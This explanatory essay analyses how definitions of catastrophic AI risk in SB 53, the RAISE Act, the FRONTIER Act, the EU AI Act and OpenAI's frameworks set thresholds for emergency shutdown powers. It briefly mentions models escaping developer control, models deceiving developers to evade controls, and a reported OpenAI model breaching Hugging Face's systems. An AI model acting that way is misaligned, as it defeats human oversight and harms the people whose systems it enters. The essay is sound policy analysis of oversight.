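# How broad definitions of catastrophic risk affect the threshold for emergency responses to AI

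## Catastrophe, emergency and threshold: the basic concepts

An emergency power over artificial intelligence is a legal authority to make a developer stop or restrict an AI model immediately, before the consultation, hearings and court review that regulation normally involves. Members of the US Congress introduced two bills in July 2026 that would create such a power, and both tie it to preventing catastrophe. The scope of the power therefore depends partly on how catastrophe is defined. Some people would limit the term to sudden mass death or destruction, while others would include severe harm to societies, economies and human welfare. Still others would prefer to govern AI without declaring emergencies.

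In one hypothetical case, a small group uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, then releases the pathogen and kills sixty people in a week. In another, AI systems take over so much paid work that millions of people fall into poverty over five years. Which case should allow a government to shut a model down at once?

Most people would probably pick the attack, although the job losses hurt vastly more people, so size can't be the whole reason. Timing also matters, and the attack involves one identifiable model that can be switched off. But if the group got what it needed from the model a month earlier, a shutdown would save none of the sixty. It would help only if someone else could soon use the same model in the same way.

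Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguished the two dangers in this way in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. For economic disruption, the company proposes wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives, a larger safety net and, according to Quartz (2026), an overhaul of unemployment insurance. Anthropic says it chose the four risk categories because the harm would be severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly within reach of near-term systems. But mass poverty is also severe and hard to reverse, so treating it differently requires another justification. The obvious place to look for one is the nature of emergency measures.

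### What makes a measure an emergency measure

Four features separate an emergency measure from ordinary regulation: speed, suspended procedure, concentrated authority and limited duration. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a useful example because it contains both kinds of rule. It is only a bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee.

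For ordinary regulation, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this officer's power as "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". This means the agency must publish a draft rule and take public comments before issuing the final text. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the first rules. If the Under Secretary later raises the size thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, the change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

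An emergency order under the same bill binds the developer as soon as the government serves it. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding. The Secretary can also skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger is too urgent to wait for them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. Except on constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, but the provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

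A single official acting quickly on thin evidence will sometimes be wrong. Emergency powers that allow this are tolerable because they expire, which limits the harm a mistake can do. Without a time limit, they would be ordinary regulation without the safeguards.

The job losses also seem poorly suited to emergency powers for this reason. An official who wanted to hold back a model for the whole five years would need about twenty consecutive 90-day orders, each resting on a fresh finding of imminent danger. In that time a legislature could pass several statutes. The objection that legislatures waste such time has some force, and Amodei himself complains, in the essay that Axios reports, that legislation moves very slowly. But emergency powers exist for cases where a legislature couldn't possibly act before people die, not for cases where it could act and hasn't.

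### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the full set of conditions that must hold before an official may use an emergency power. It has seven parts, and the two imagined cases differ on most of them.

| Part | Question | Biological attack | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | What sort of damage counts? | Death | Poverty and lost work |
| Severity | How much of it? | Sixty people | Millions of people |
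| Probability | How likely must it be? | The chance that someone repeats the attack | A forecast about the whole labour market |
| Imminence | How soon? | Days or weeks | Years |
| Causal link | How much must the AI system contribute? | One model gave one group specific help | Many models, and the choices of many employers |
| Standard of evidence | How well must officials show all this? | Model logs and laboratory findings | Statistics with several possible explanations |
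| Who decides | Whose judgement counts? | An official who can act within hours | A legislature has time to act |

The FRONTIER Act covers death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways: a model helps someone develop or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which must arise from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the bill doesn't define this as a percentage, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. The bill excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

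The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "present" and "impending" describe the risk, not the harm. On a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the deaths would come in three years. A court might well read the phrase more strictly, and the section's title, which refers to emergency orders, would support that.

A final order needs a written statement of the facts and reasons behind it. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has proposed a standard that sounds more demanding. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would then take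 effect immediately, and courts would review it afterward. These recommendations would need legislation.

The proposals differ most clearly on who decides. The other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. At state level, the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* suggests making a governor's powers depend on findings by a technical body independent of the company involved, and letting a declaration lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for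 leaving unclear who may activate a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified.

A definition of catastrophe settles only the first two parts, the kind of harm and its severity. People who agree that sixty deaths from a pathogen are a catastrophe can still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of it justifies a shutdown, whether an anonymous tip is enough evidence, or whether a model that only summarised a textbook is partly to blame. If a legislature added mass impoverishment to the definition and changed nothing else, job losses on that scale would legally be a catastrophe, but a shutdown order over them would probably still fail because the harm is years off and no single model causes it. Under a statute that requires little beyond a catastrophe, the same amendment could make shutdown orders much easier to justify.

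Legal drafting makes this less clear, because statutes tend to define catastrophic *risk*, which combines a harm with its likelihood. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers probability and causal contribution as well as harm, so amending it could change four parts of the trigger at once. Anyone judging a proposal to widen the definition has to check which parts would change.

The kinds of harm a definition counts and the severity it requires depend on each other. A threshold of a billion dollars is demanding if only property damage counts. If lost wages counted too, a million workers who each lost a thousand dollars would reach it. Adding a kind of harm can thus lower the severity required even if the number stays the same. Lawmakers differ on which harms to include. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts the casualty and dollar thresholds of American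 bills with the European Union's wider list, which includes rights violations and environmental harm.

### How an issue comes to be treated as a threat

A trigger states what the law requires, but it doesn't explain why people accept drastic action against one danger and ignore another that kills more of them. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the best-known explanation, the theory of securitisation. The theory grew out of a 1990s dispute much like the present one, in which some scholars wanted to extend the idea of security from military defence to poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan and Wæver, who worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, worried about the implications of applying the word "security" to these issues.

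Securitisation, in their sense, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that others accept measures beyond ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes a securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, who declares that an existential threat endangers a referent object, the thing in need of protection. Once an audience accepts the claim, the actor gains licence for extraordinary measures. The declaration is what philosophers call a speech act, an utterance that itself performs an action, as when someone names a ship or says "I do" at a wedding.

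Suppose the Commerce Secretary announces that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and orders the model taken offline. The Secretary is the securitising actor, the pathogen is the existential threat, the population is the referent object and the shutdown is the extraordinary measure. The audience might be Congress, the courts or the public. If the audience refuses to go along, the Secretary has made only an unsuccessful attempt, which the theory calls a securitising move.

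"Existential" has a looser meaning in securitisation theory than in debates about AI, where existential risk means human extinction or a loss from which humanity could never recover. In the theory, the thing whose survival is at stake, called the referent object, can be a state, a religious community, an industry or even a local species. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed five sectors in which securitisation can happen: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. A politician could therefore securitise the job losses, with the national economy as the referent object.

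The choice of referent object affects who has to be persuaded. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and the press. Government documents were divided between a language of threats, which emphasises adversaries and urgent action, and a language of risks, which favours prevention through regulation. The technical organisations tended to present AI as a danger to all humanity. Such a danger calls for agreement among governments, whereas one government can act alone to protect its national security. The sample is small and entirely American, but the contrast is plausible.

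Frazier cites a 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. There is clearly an audience for securitising moves, but people who tell a pollster that a danger is real would not necessarily accept a particular shutdown order.

Securitisation theory describes how issues come to be treated as threats, not whether the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say explicitly that a successful securitisation shows only that the portrayal persuaded people. Critical Legal Thinking gives the standard example that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has justified large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. An audience can accept a false alarm or ignore a true one, so calling the danger from AI "securitised" is no argument that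 it isn't real. Some critics of the Copenhagen School even hold that climate change is grave enough that governments *should* securitise it.

The theory also fits a statutory emergency power imperfectly. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it one, and that by doing so they claim a right to use whatever means are necessary. A written trigger is an attempt to prevent this by having the legislature decide in advance which declarations will count and which measures they allow. How well that works depends on how tightly the legislature has written the seven parts.

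### What widening could do

Wæver argued that if security covers every need an individual has, it takes in the whole social and political agenda and the concept ends up "emptied of content". He thought the definition could still include non-military threats without losing what is distinctive about security, provided they too were urgent and could undercut a state's capacity to govern itself. On this view, an economic collapse that left a government unable to deal with anything else would qualify, but a slow decline in wages would not.

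Buzan acknowledged that it is hard to say where that line falls. In a passage quoted in *Security According to Buzan* (Stone, 2009), he called survival the "bottom line" of security but said that security also reasonably includes many concerns about the conditions of existence. He did not specify the point at which those concerns stop being urgent enough to be called security issues.

A wider definition of catastrophe could have two opposite effects when applied to AI, because "threshold" can mean two things. The practical threshold is how bad a situation must look before officials, developers and the public treat it as an emergency. The legal threshold is what the law requires before an official may act.

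Broadening the definition of catastrophe might raise the threshold for emergency responses in practice. Emergency measures depend on a shared sense that the danger is unlike ordinary problems. If officials use "catastrophe" for both an engineered pathogen and a bad decade in the labour market, people learn less from the word. They may then wait for more proof before acting, even when the warning is about a pathogen.

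The legal threshold might fall simply because more events qualify. The Cato Institute notes that American state emergency laws, many written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster under such a law can gain powers to suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The governor could use these powers against an AI company without anyone having decided that they suit the case.

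Both effects could occur together. A government might have the legal power to suspend a model over its effect on wages, and later find that hardly anyone cooperates when it warns of an attack. But the practical threshold might not rise at all. The Cato Institute fears that talk of catastrophe will "normalize the invocation of emergency powers" before any actual emergency occurs. If that happened, officials would use those powers sooner.

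The two claims also need different evidence. One can mostly determine how far a legal threshold has fallen by reading all seven parts of the statute. Finding out whether alarms become less effective requires evidence of how people respond to warnings, however carefully the statute is drafted.

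## How existing definitions of catastrophic AI harm differ

One definition of catastrophe can be broader than another in at least four ways. It can require less severe harm, count more kinds of harm, add up the harm from many separate incidents, or accept a looser connection between the harm and an AI system. A legislature can make a definition broader in one of these ways and narrower in another. For example, California's SB 53, with which New York later aligned its own law, sets a damage threshold that a severe hailstorm could reach, but counts the damage only if a weapon, a crime or a model that escapes control is involved.

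### What the texts require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give anyone the power to shut a model down. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely matches the FRONTIER Act's, according to the text in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It has the same thresholds of fifty casualties or a billion dollars in property damage, requires a single incident and a material contribution from the model, and lists the same three routes to harm: expert-level help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, and an escape from control.

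Summaries of the law can misstate how these conditions combine. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, lists evading control as an alternative to fifty deaths, which implies that evading control is catastrophic by itself. Under the statute, it counts only if it could also contribute to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the law close to California's from January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as the same, but Wiley's *New York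 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes an extra condition, under which evading control counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 also contains that phrase, but in its definition of a reportable incident, where it applies to models that deceive their developers. If Wiley is right, New York's definition of catastrophic risk is partly circular. The practical difference is probably small, since an escape has to threaten mass harm under either law. The amendments may have mattered more for causation. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the earlier New York bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, whereas a model can materially contribute to an attack that was never likely. The governor sought the amendments because the bill was too vague, but they arguably made it broader in this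 respect.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and gives no casualty or dollar figure. Article 3 defines it as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security.

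Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The article's wording requires only that such a request be "necessary and appropriate". For requests to take mitigation measures, it also requires a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A court might apply this stricter condition to both kinds of request, but as the text is written, Europe's strongest measure hardly depends on the definition of systemic risk.

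Companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The earlier, undated *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals". OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

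OpenAI's severity threshold covers economic damage of any kind, but five tests narrow the set of capabilities that the company tracks most closely. A capability must have a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, and the company must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". Only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement currently pass. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its 2025 framework update, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

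The legal definitions have begun to influence OpenAI's own. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Code. The framework uses the European term "systemic risk" and defines it to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which combines California's wording with OpenAI's.

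Scholars who study threats to all of humanity use a much higher threshold. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be a global catastrophe, while one causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not. They deliberately left the threshold between those figures vague.

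| Definition | Severity | Kinds of harm | Single incident? | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Death, injury or property loss, by three routes | Yes | The model materially contributes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, perhaps with a stricter test for escapes | Yes | As in SB 53 |
| AI Act, systemic risk | "Significant impact", with no figure | Health, safety, security, rights, society as a whole | No | The risk is specific to the most capable models |
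| Code of Practice, named risks | No figure | Four named risks | No | As in the AI Act |
| Commission's power to restrict | "Necessary and appropriate" | No list | No | The source is a general-purpose model |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Death, injury, any economic damage | No, but tracked harms must be immediate or irremediable | For tracked harms, a pathway that older tools did not offer |
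| Bostrom and Ćirković | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or $10 billion and $10 trillion | Any serious damage to human well-being | No | None |

### A low threshold for a short list of harms

SB 53's threshold of a billion dollars in property damage is low compared with the losses from natural disasters. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 28 weather and climate disasters in 2023 that each cost the country at least a billion dollars, and 27 in 2024. People outside the affected region regarded few of these events as catastrophes. The comparison is rough because the agency includes some losses, such as interrupted business, that might not count as property damage under SB 53.

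SB 53 also defines property as "tangible or intangible", so the loss needn't involve physical destruction. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If an AI model had done the same without meaningful human supervision, the theft would have met California's definition of catastrophic harm, even though nobody was hurt.

The category stays small because the definition covers only harm caused in certain listed ways. If a model gave millions of people bad financial advice, they could lose far more than a billion dollars, and none of that loss would count. The low dollar threshold is also fairly harmless in a law that mainly requires developers to write documents, but it would matter much more if reaching it triggered a power to shut down AI systems.

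SB 53 has a tier below catastrophic risk called "critical safety incidents", which includes a loss of control that injures a single person. Developers must report these incidents to the state within fifteen days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can therefore learn about smaller harms without calling them catastrophes. The law requires an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of what counts as catastrophic.

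### A survey in which nearly every risk could be catastrophic

A very different definition comes from a survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The team recruited 272 people in 37 countries from universities, companies, government and civil society. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Some came by invitation or a colleague's referral, and others nominated themselves through a public form.

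The experts picked the risks they knew about from a list of 24, which ranged from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought the harm would be over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

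The guide counted harm as catastrophic if it met any one of several descriptions. These included over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial loss, and outcomes with no numerical threshold, such as global democratic collapse, a total surveillance state, or a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. The guide covered ten areas of harm and didn't require the harm in any of them to come from a single incident.

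Under this definition, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing new was done. All 24 stayed at 5% or more with the extra safeguards. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by two others that stayed above 10% with safeguards.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
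|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Environmental harm | Over 12% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 11% | 11% |

These percentages can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and catastrophes in different categories would probably share causes. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, assuming independence would put the chance of at least one at about 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

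The surveyed experts also gave governments and the developers of general-purpose models most of the responsibility for acting, and judged users and the wider public most vulnerable. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any single risk, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked first.

### Why the category is so full

Three quarters of the listed risks passed 10%, possibly because AI is extremely dangerous, because the definition is very easy to meet, or because the survey reached unusually worried people.

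Dividing each text's money threshold by its casualty threshold gives the financial damage that counts the same as one casualty. This is about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured in SB 53, something like $100 million in OpenAI's round numbers, $1 million in Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figures, and $100,000 per death in the Delphi definition. Relative to deaths, financial loss therefore qualifies far more easily under the Delphi definition than under the others.

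It is also unclear how large a financial loss the experts thought was needed to meet the definition. The guide described losses from $100 billion upwards as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", but $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Experts who relied on that description would have imagined something far worse than those who relied on the dollar figure. The team had first set the figure at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a category.

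Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definition's alternative criteria aren't equivalent, so its inconsistency is as much a problem as its breadth. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. In that case, the threshold would be too high for political harm and too low for financial loss.

One of the 24 risks was the welfare of AI systems themselves, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the column on human rights, and several commented that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. This risk still came out at 5% or more. It is therefore hard to treat the fact that all 24 risks reached 5% as a considered judgement about each of them. An expert who is unsure how to divide 100 points among five boxes may well leave a few points in every box.

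Averages can produce the same effect. If nine experts in ten gave catastrophe no chance and the tenth gave it 50%, the average would be 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about this end of the scale.

The choice of experts probably raised the estimates as well. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think a danger is trivial seldom choose to work on it. They also rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, which may have been the ones that concerned them most. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with safeguards. The study cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

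Forecasting tournaments have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The gap between these estimates and those of Saeri and colleagues is hard to interpret because the tournaments also defined catastrophe differently, with one setting the threshold as high as 800 million deaths. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from who made the estimates and how much from the threshold. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is weak support because an estimate of 10% would agree with one of 1% by that standard.

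The experts' beliefs about AI must explain some of their answers, because they distinguished between risks. Dangerous capabilities scored well above false information, and experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk from competition much more than the risk from inequality. These comparisons are imperfect because different people rated different risks and may have had different thresholds in mind, perhaps a million deaths for weapons and $100 billion for unemployment.

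The definition and the answer format probably explain most of why all 24 risks registered, and selection probably explains part of why the percentages were so high. The case for real alarm rests mainly on the top of the list, where weapons and dangerous capabilities stood at about 21%. A stricter definition would be least likely to exclude the scenarios that experts had in mind for those risks. A better test would be to ask the same panel the same questions with only the million-deaths alternative available.

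Saeri and colleagues observe that under many systems of risk governance, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and would require action. That standard may be right for ordinary regulation, but as a trigger for emergency powers it would cover 18 kinds of risk at once and give an official little help in choosing between them.

### Four cases

The table below shows whether each of four cases would meet each definition. In the first, described earlier, a small group makes a pathogen with a model's help and kills 60 people. In the second, a model escapes its developer's control but does no damage. In the third, 200 people take their own lives in a year after conversations with chatbots that appear to have contributed. In the fourth, AI costs workers $300 billion in wages without any single incident.

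| Definition | Attack, 60 deaths | Escape, no damage | 200 suicides | $300 billion in lost wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Only if it reveals a risk of mass harm | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | As in SB 53, perhaps stricter | No | No |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Probably | Arguably | Arguably |
| Code of Practice, named risks | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI, severe harm | No | No | No | Yes, but outside the tracked categories |
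| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Delphi guide | No, level 3 of 5 | No, level 1 | No, level 4 | Yes, level 5 |

The attack meets SB 53's definition only if the model gave the group help that it couldn't have found from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot offered the same help. Sixty deaths are far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands, but OpenAI would probably still require strong safeguards on such a model before release, because its framework is based on what a model enables people to do. A model that helps novices make a known pathogen reaches the "High" level even if no one has died. OpenAI uses the death threshold to choose which dangers to monitor, and a small attack can show that a model could enable a large one.

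The escape is difficult for a similar reason. Nothing bad has happened, so a definition of harm excludes it, but a definition of risk may not. Such a case is plausible, since Free Press Journal reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in 2026, although that incident was more serious than a harmless escape. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, or a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The developer might not have to report a model that got out through a badly configured network without deceiving or hurting anyone.

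The suicides number four times California's threshold of fifty deaths but still fall short on the definition's other three requirements. Each death is a separate incident. None involves a weapon, an escape or one of the listed crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft). In almost every case, people would also dispute whether a chatbot materially contributed. Lowering the threshold from fifty to ten wouldn't bring these deaths under the definition, and deleting the words "single incident" wouldn't be enough by itself.

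Europe's definition could cover harm from chatbots that encourage vulnerable people, as an effect on public health, if the risk were specific to the most capable models. That condition is an obstacle because fairly weak chatbots can also encourage a vulnerable person. The Code's category of harmful manipulation is a poor fit too, since it concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and chatbots can cause this harm without any strategy.

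A $300 billion loss of wages is large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. Those criteria require the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, whereas lost wages build up gradually and a government could make good much of the loss through taxes and benefits. The loss probably doesn't meet California's definition either, because future wages are not property that someone has damaged. Under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, the case is undecided because the loss falls in the range they left vague.

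Neither SB 53's definition nor the Delphi guide's is simply broader than the other, because they classify two of the four cases in opposite ways. SB 53 covers the attack but excludes the wage case. The guide rates the wage case as catastrophic and places the attack two levels lower, below the suicides.

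## The case for a narrow definition

California's definition counts sixty deaths from a pathogen and ignores $300 billion in lost wages. One can defend that choice without claiming that poverty matters less than terrorism, by starting from what people will accept in an emergency:

1. Emergency measures succeed only if legislators, courts, companies and the public broadly accept them.
2. People accept them only when the danger seems unlike the problems that governments handle every day.
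3. Each ordinary-seeming harm that a government adds to the category of catastrophe makes the category look more ordinary.
4. A broader definition therefore makes emergency measures harder to justify, including when a sudden disaster makes them most necessary.

Even someone who thinks mass unemployment is the worst thing AI could plausibly cause can accept every step of this "dilution argument". They might leave unemployment out of the definition so that the term still gets people's attention when officials use it on the day of an attack.

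### Where the argument comes from

The third premise goes back to the dispute over the word "security". Stephen Walt, in *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (1991), defined his field as the study of the threat, use and control of military force. Some scholars wanted to add poverty, AIDS, drug abuse and environmental hazards. Walt replied that pollution, child abuse and recessions would then count as threats to security too, and that the field would lose its "intellectual coherence". He also thought this would make it harder to solve any of these problems, though he agreed that they deserved sustained attention. But he was deciding what an academic field should study, and a field can lose its coherence without anyone ignoring an emergency warning.

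Daniel Deudney argued in a 1990 article on the environment that if everything that reduces human well-being is a security threat, the term becomes "a loose synonym of 'bad'" (quoted by E-International Relations). Disease, ageing and accidents routinely kill people, but they are not usually called threats to national security.

Deudney says little more about dilution. In a shorter version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991, he mostly argues that national security offers the wrong remedies for environmental problems. Armies are secretive, hierarchical and trained to kill, whereas repairing the environment means changing how ordinary people farm, build houses and treat waste. He adds that polluters, unlike attackers, mostly don't intend harm. He also doubts that environmentalists would gain much from the urgency associated with national security, because people tire of crises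 and crash programmes are often bad. His example is the energy crisis of the 1970s, which left the United States with a failed synthetic-fuels scheme and complicated price controls.

In his 1995 chapter, Wæver argues that adding things to protect, such as individuals or humanity, dilutes the concept of security. He does not extend this objection to new sources of danger to the state. On remedies, he cites Richard Moss, who warned that centralised state responses suit an invasion but seldom suit environmental problems. He also quotes Buzan's suggestion that slow, "process-type" threats call for economic remedies. Making producers and consumers count environmental costs might achieve more than giving the state emergency powers modelled on war.

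The US response to the thinning ozone layer in the late 1980s may be an example. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, Marc Levy thought the response worked well partly because people saw the problem as a chemical and public health hazard rather than a security threat.

The argument about remedies also applies to AI. Switching off one model would do little for wages if employers could buy a similar model elsewhere. This is a reason to exclude job losses from an emergency trigger, even if the public considers them catastrophic.

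But this argument supports a different boundary from the one in California's law. Suppose most of the 200 people who took their own lives in the earlier example had used the same chatbot. Suspending that chatbot might be the right remedy, even though the law's definition excludes those deaths.

Walt and Deudney worried that the word "security" would no longer help anyone think clearly if it covered too many things, and Wæver's phrase "emptied of content" expresses much the same concern. None of the three claims that people would also stop responding to warnings. The dilution argument adds that prediction about the public and officials, which experiments on warnings can help to test.

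### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1 is much truer of some measures than of others. If a government wants ten million people to stop using a program tonight, most of them have to believe the government. A shutdown order under the FRONTIER Act requires far less public belief, because the developer's engineers can carry it out. Public doubt wouldn't stop that order, though it might make the Secretary reluctant to renew it or discourage Congress from creating the power. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* reports that some scholars describe securitisation as a long negotiation among several audiences. That description fits AI better than a single moment of public acceptance does, and it implies that a government may still be able to act after one audience rejects its case.

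Premise 2 is too strong. Floods return to the same valleys, and few people object when a governor declares an emergency over one. The event is familiar, but the water is rising and no ordinary procedure will stop it in time. So people probably need to see that a situation is urgent, not that it is strange. With that change the premise is believable, but it also covers some economic harms. If AI systems suddenly brought down a country's payment network, nobody would mistake it for an ordinary problem, even though the damage would be purely financial.

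The argument is weakest at premise 3, which treats being exceptional as a property of the category. "Crime" includes both shoplifting and murder, yet people still take murder seriously, because they mostly react to what has happened. If the Commerce Secretary announces that someone has released a pathogen and sixty people are dead, it hardly matters that the same statute also mentions unemployment, since most listeners will never have read it.

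Wæver's theory counts against the premise. He treats the security label as a political choice about how to handle an issue, and thinks any sector could become the most pressing one at a particular time. On this view, a recession might be an emergency one year and a routine policy problem the next. Wæver, Buzan and de Wilde also answered the charge of incoherence in their 1998 book, which, according to a University of Chicago summary, offers a method for distinguishing securitisation from ordinary politicisation. If the method works, a category can be broad without everything in it being treated as an emergency.

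Defenders of premise 3 can reasonably reply that the public often can't see the event. Imagine that a model has escaped its developer's control and so far done nothing. The logs are secret and the experts disagree, so people have to rely mostly on how officials describe the event. If officials have already used "catastrophic AI risk" to describe three bad employment reports, people can infer less from the phrase than they could before.

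Dilution is a more serious worry for dangers that nobody can observe yet, such as loss of control, than for an attack with known victims. Even for unobserved dangers, dilution comes from the alarms that officials raise. A statute could list unemployment as a catastrophic risk for twenty years without causing any dilution, provided nobody declared an emergency over it.

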